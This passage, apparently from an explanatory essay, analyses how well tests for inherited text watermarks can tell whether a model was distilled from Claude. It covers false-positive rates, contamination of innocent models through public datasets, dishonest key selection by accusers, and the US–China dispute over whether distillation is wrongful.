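| 1% | 25.23% | about 570,000 |
| 5% | 26.15% | about 23,000 |

These figures are pessimistic because a real student doesn't learn the mix perfectly. The fine-tuned students in the earlier experiments showed about a third of the bias this calculation predicts, which would raise the required number of tokens about ninefold. Claude's watermark also works differently from a green list. But the trend matters more than the exact numbers. If the watermarked share of the web rises tenfold, a test needs only a hundredth as much text to flag a developer who never used the teacher.

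Only the share of text watermarked with the tested key matters, since a test for Claude's key doesn't detect another company's watermark. The danger is therefore greatest for the most widely used models. It also varies by subject. A tester might choose programming advice because the suspect competes there, but that might also be the subject on which the web contains the most text by Claude.

Public datasets could cause a stronger false accusation. Developers and researchers publish collections of machine-written answers for others to train on. The problems in *Watermark Basins*, for example, came from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of reasoning traces. If someone published watermarked answers from Claude, a small company could download them and fine-tune on nothing else. Its model would look the same as one whose developer had paid for the answers, but the company might never have had contact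 with Anthropic or reason to suspect where the text came from.

The watermark could also pass through several models in turn. When all the training data was watermarked, the student in the earlier experiments kept about 5 of the teacher's 23 percentage points of bias. If a second student trained only on the first student's text and kept the same fraction, it would have a bias of about 1.1 points. This figure is a rough extrapolation, since the experiments described above did not follow a text watermark through two generations. But a bias of that size would reach z = 4 with only about 25,000 tokens, so the watermark might still be detectable in a model two steps removed from the teacher.

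Starting from an open model that already carries the watermark would have a similar effect. Developers often fine-tune such a model on their own data, and a student in the earlier experiments kept about 70% of its bias after further fine-tuning. The resulting model would then be radioactive even though its developer hadn't trained on any watermarked text.

These routes make the test less useful for assigning blame between countries. If a Chinese company distilled a watermarked version of Claude and published the resulting model's weights, an American company's model trained on that model's answers could also inherit Claude's watermark. The Ministry of Commerce says that some American companies do train on answers from Chinese models.

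The most useful way for an accuser to distinguish these cases from deliberate collection is to keep the answers sent to the suspicious accounts, then run the same supervised test on them and on comparable answers sent to other customers. The two sets should give similar results if the suspect model learned the watermark from the web, but the suspicious accounts' answers should give a far stronger signal if the model trained on them. Account records could then connect the accounts to the developer. But the comparison requires the teacher's owner to store large amounts of customers' text, which raises the privacy problem that Aaronson hoped a watermark would avoid.

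### How many of the flagged models are guilty?

Suppose a company tests 200 models, 10 of which were distilled from its teacher without permission. In *Watermark Basins*, the basin test with a three-token window flagged 65% of students at a 1% false-positive rate and 45% at a 0.1% rate. At the 1% rate, the company would expect to flag 6.5 of the 10 distilled models and 1.9 of the other 190, so about 77% of the flagged models would be distilled ones. At the 0.1% rate, it would expect to flag 4.5 distilled models and 0.19 others, which raises that share to about 96%.

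The probability that an accusation is right therefore depends on how many of the tested models were distilled without permission, so a false-positive rate of 1% doesn't make an accusation 99% certain. If only 2 of the 200 were, the looser threshold would give, on average, 1.3 correct accusations and about 2 false ones, so most accusations would be wrong. If the company tested a single model, and account records already suggested a 50% chance that it was distilled without permission, a positive result would raise that probability to more than 98%.

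The stricter threshold misses an average of 5.5 of the 10 guilty models, up from 3.5. It helps only if the test still finds enough guilty models. The closed-model token test with the same window flagged about 1.3% of students at the 0.1% threshold. Applied to the 200 models, it would correctly flag an average of 0.13 models and falsely flag 0.19, so most of the flagged models would be innocent.

These calculations assume that the 190 innocent models have no link to the key. Now suppose that 20 of the innocent developers trained on a public dataset containing watermarked answers, and that the test flags their models as often as it flags the guilty ones.

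| Innocent models with the watermark | True- and false-positive rates | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Guilty among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 190 | 65% and 1% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 77% |
| 0 of 190 | 45% and 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.19 | 96% |
| 20 of 190 | 65% and 1% | 6.5 | 14.7 | 31% |
| 20 of 190 | 45% and 0.1% | 4.5 | 9.2 | 33% |

In this version, a stricter threshold hardly helps. It protects developers whose models have no connection to the key, but the 20 models did learn from the teacher's text, and the test correctly detects that. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ would separate the two groups no better than one of 10⁻³. Only evidence about how the developers obtained the text can do so.

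The detection rates are also optimistic for real cases, because they come from tests in which the student's training data was entirely watermarked and the tester knew the subject of that data. A company that tests 200 commercial models will rarely have both advantages.

### One key and many suspects

The expected number of false accusations, 1.9, is an average over possible keys, as is the false-positive rate, so a company that uses one key could get a very different number.

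Suppose nine in ten keys never flag an innocent model, while the tenth happens to match patterns common in language models' output and flags 10% of innocent models. The average false-positive rate is then 1%, as promised, but a company with the bad key would wrongly flag about 19 of the 190 innocent models. With a true-positive rate of 65%, only about a quarter of the models it flagged would be guilty.

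Models that generate similar text tend to get similar scores under a fixed key, even if none of them was trained on the teacher's output, so false positives are correlated. Twenty flagged models would therefore not be twenty independent pieces of evidence that the test works.

In the basin test, the tester also prepares the probe, the reference gradients and the list of common directions once and reuses them for every suspect. This saves a lot of computation, but a chance resemblance between ordinary text and the real key's reference gradient would affect every suspect's result in the same way. Asking a suspect more questions would not remove the error, because the questions don't cause it. New decoy keys wouldn't remove it either, because the resemblance is to the real key's gradient.

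As a safeguard, the company can run the whole test, with the real key, on models that can't have learned the watermark. If the watermark is new, any model that finished training before it was introduced will do. If the test flags many of these models, the company shouldn't use that key to accuse anyone. An older version of the suspect model would be an especially good comparison because its text probably has many of the same patterns.

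But the tester can't use older models to find errors caused by watermarked web text, because those models were not trained on any. Finding these errors requires recent models from developers who certainly did not distil the teacher. Such developers will become harder to find as more companies train on machine-written text.

### Who holds the key in a dispute?

The teacher's owner normally holds the watermark key and is also the accuser in a dispute, which seriously weakens any claim that rests on the test alone. In the procedure of *Watermark Basins*, the owner or a third party the owner authorizes runs the test and also chooses the subject and the questions. An accuser who tries ten subjects and reports only the one with the lowest p-value can raise the false-positive rate to as much as ten times the stated rate.

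Choosing a key after the fact would be worse, because with 999 decoys, a dishonest accuser could try 1,000 random keys on an innocent model and expect one of them to reach the minimum p-value of 0.001. It would be practically impossible to get a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from the token test this way. The accuser could rule out such tricks by committing to the key, the subject and the threshold before the suspect model is released, for instance by depositing them with a neutral party.

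The other side could also check that the key was in use. Customers hold many texts that the teacher generated before the dispute began, and if the key is genuine, the ordinary detector should find its watermark in them. A key chosen to incriminate the suspect would almost certainly fail this check.

However, others can verify the main result only with the key or a program that uses it. Publishing the key would make the watermark far easier to remove, so an owner will want to show the key only to a court's expert or another trusted examiner. The expert could rerun the test on clean models and on the suspect model, but would still depend on the owner to run the teacher under the decoy keys for the basin test.

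According to Anthropic, regulators, law enforcement, news organizations, fact-checkers and independent researchers can already apply to use its detector in a private preview. That service checks whether a text or file carries Claude's mark, but a test for radioactivity needs a separate score for each token because the tester has to de-duplicate the tokens. A simple verdict on each passage would miss most inherited watermarks.

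If the suspect model's weights aren't public, its developer can also alter the evidence by changing the model during the investigation or giving the tester's account different answers. The tester should therefore collect the answers before making the accusation, preferably through several accounts, and have a third party keep a copy.

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider can forge a watermark, so even a valid p-value computed with a genuine key doesn't prove that the marked text came from the teacher.

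### Is training on a model's outputs wrongful?

Both sides in the dispute accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and the NSA, CISA and FBI recognize it as useful in research. The two sides disagree about whether it is wrongful when a competitor does it without permission.

The American case is strongest on how the companies gained access. Anthropic alleges that they used fraudulent accounts and violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. The agencies also accuse them of breaking the terms of use and evading geographic limits. If these allegations are true, the companies obtained the answers by deception, whatever the law says about training on them.

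American officials go further and treat the result as stolen property. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that covert, industrial-scale distillation can "cross the line into IP theft". He threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organizations that face export restrictions. On this view, a competitor who systematically extracts valuable capabilities from a model's answers benefits from years of expensive development without paying for it. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

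The Chinese government replies that these accusations have no legal basis. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarizes the government's argument that distillation is an ordinary commercial practice and that American security agencies are intervening on behalf of private companies. The Commerce Ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, since American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. It has promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies on these grounds.

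The American position has legal difficulties even without the charge of hypocrisy. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so the teacher's owner can do little under its terms of service against a developer who found the answers in a public dataset. US copyright law protects works by human authors, so it is doubtful that a model's answers qualify. Trade secret law fits poorly because any paying customer can read the answers, though an owner could reply that the secret is the capability behind millions of answers, not any single one. American developers have also trained their own models on books and articles without the authors' permission, and several are defending that practice in court as fair, so it would be hard for them to argue that a competitor who trains on someone else's text is committing theft.

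That comparison is incomplete, because many of those books and articles were available to anyone, while the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to reach a service that was closed to them. The case against them is therefore stronger as a complaint about access than as a general claim that nobody may train on a model's outputs. An inherited watermark would help show that a model was trained on the answers, but the complaint about access would still depend on the account records.

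Terms of use also differ between teachers. A developer may publish a model and let anyone train on its outputs. A student of that model could test positive for radioactivity as clearly as a student of Claude, even though the student's developer did nothing wrong.
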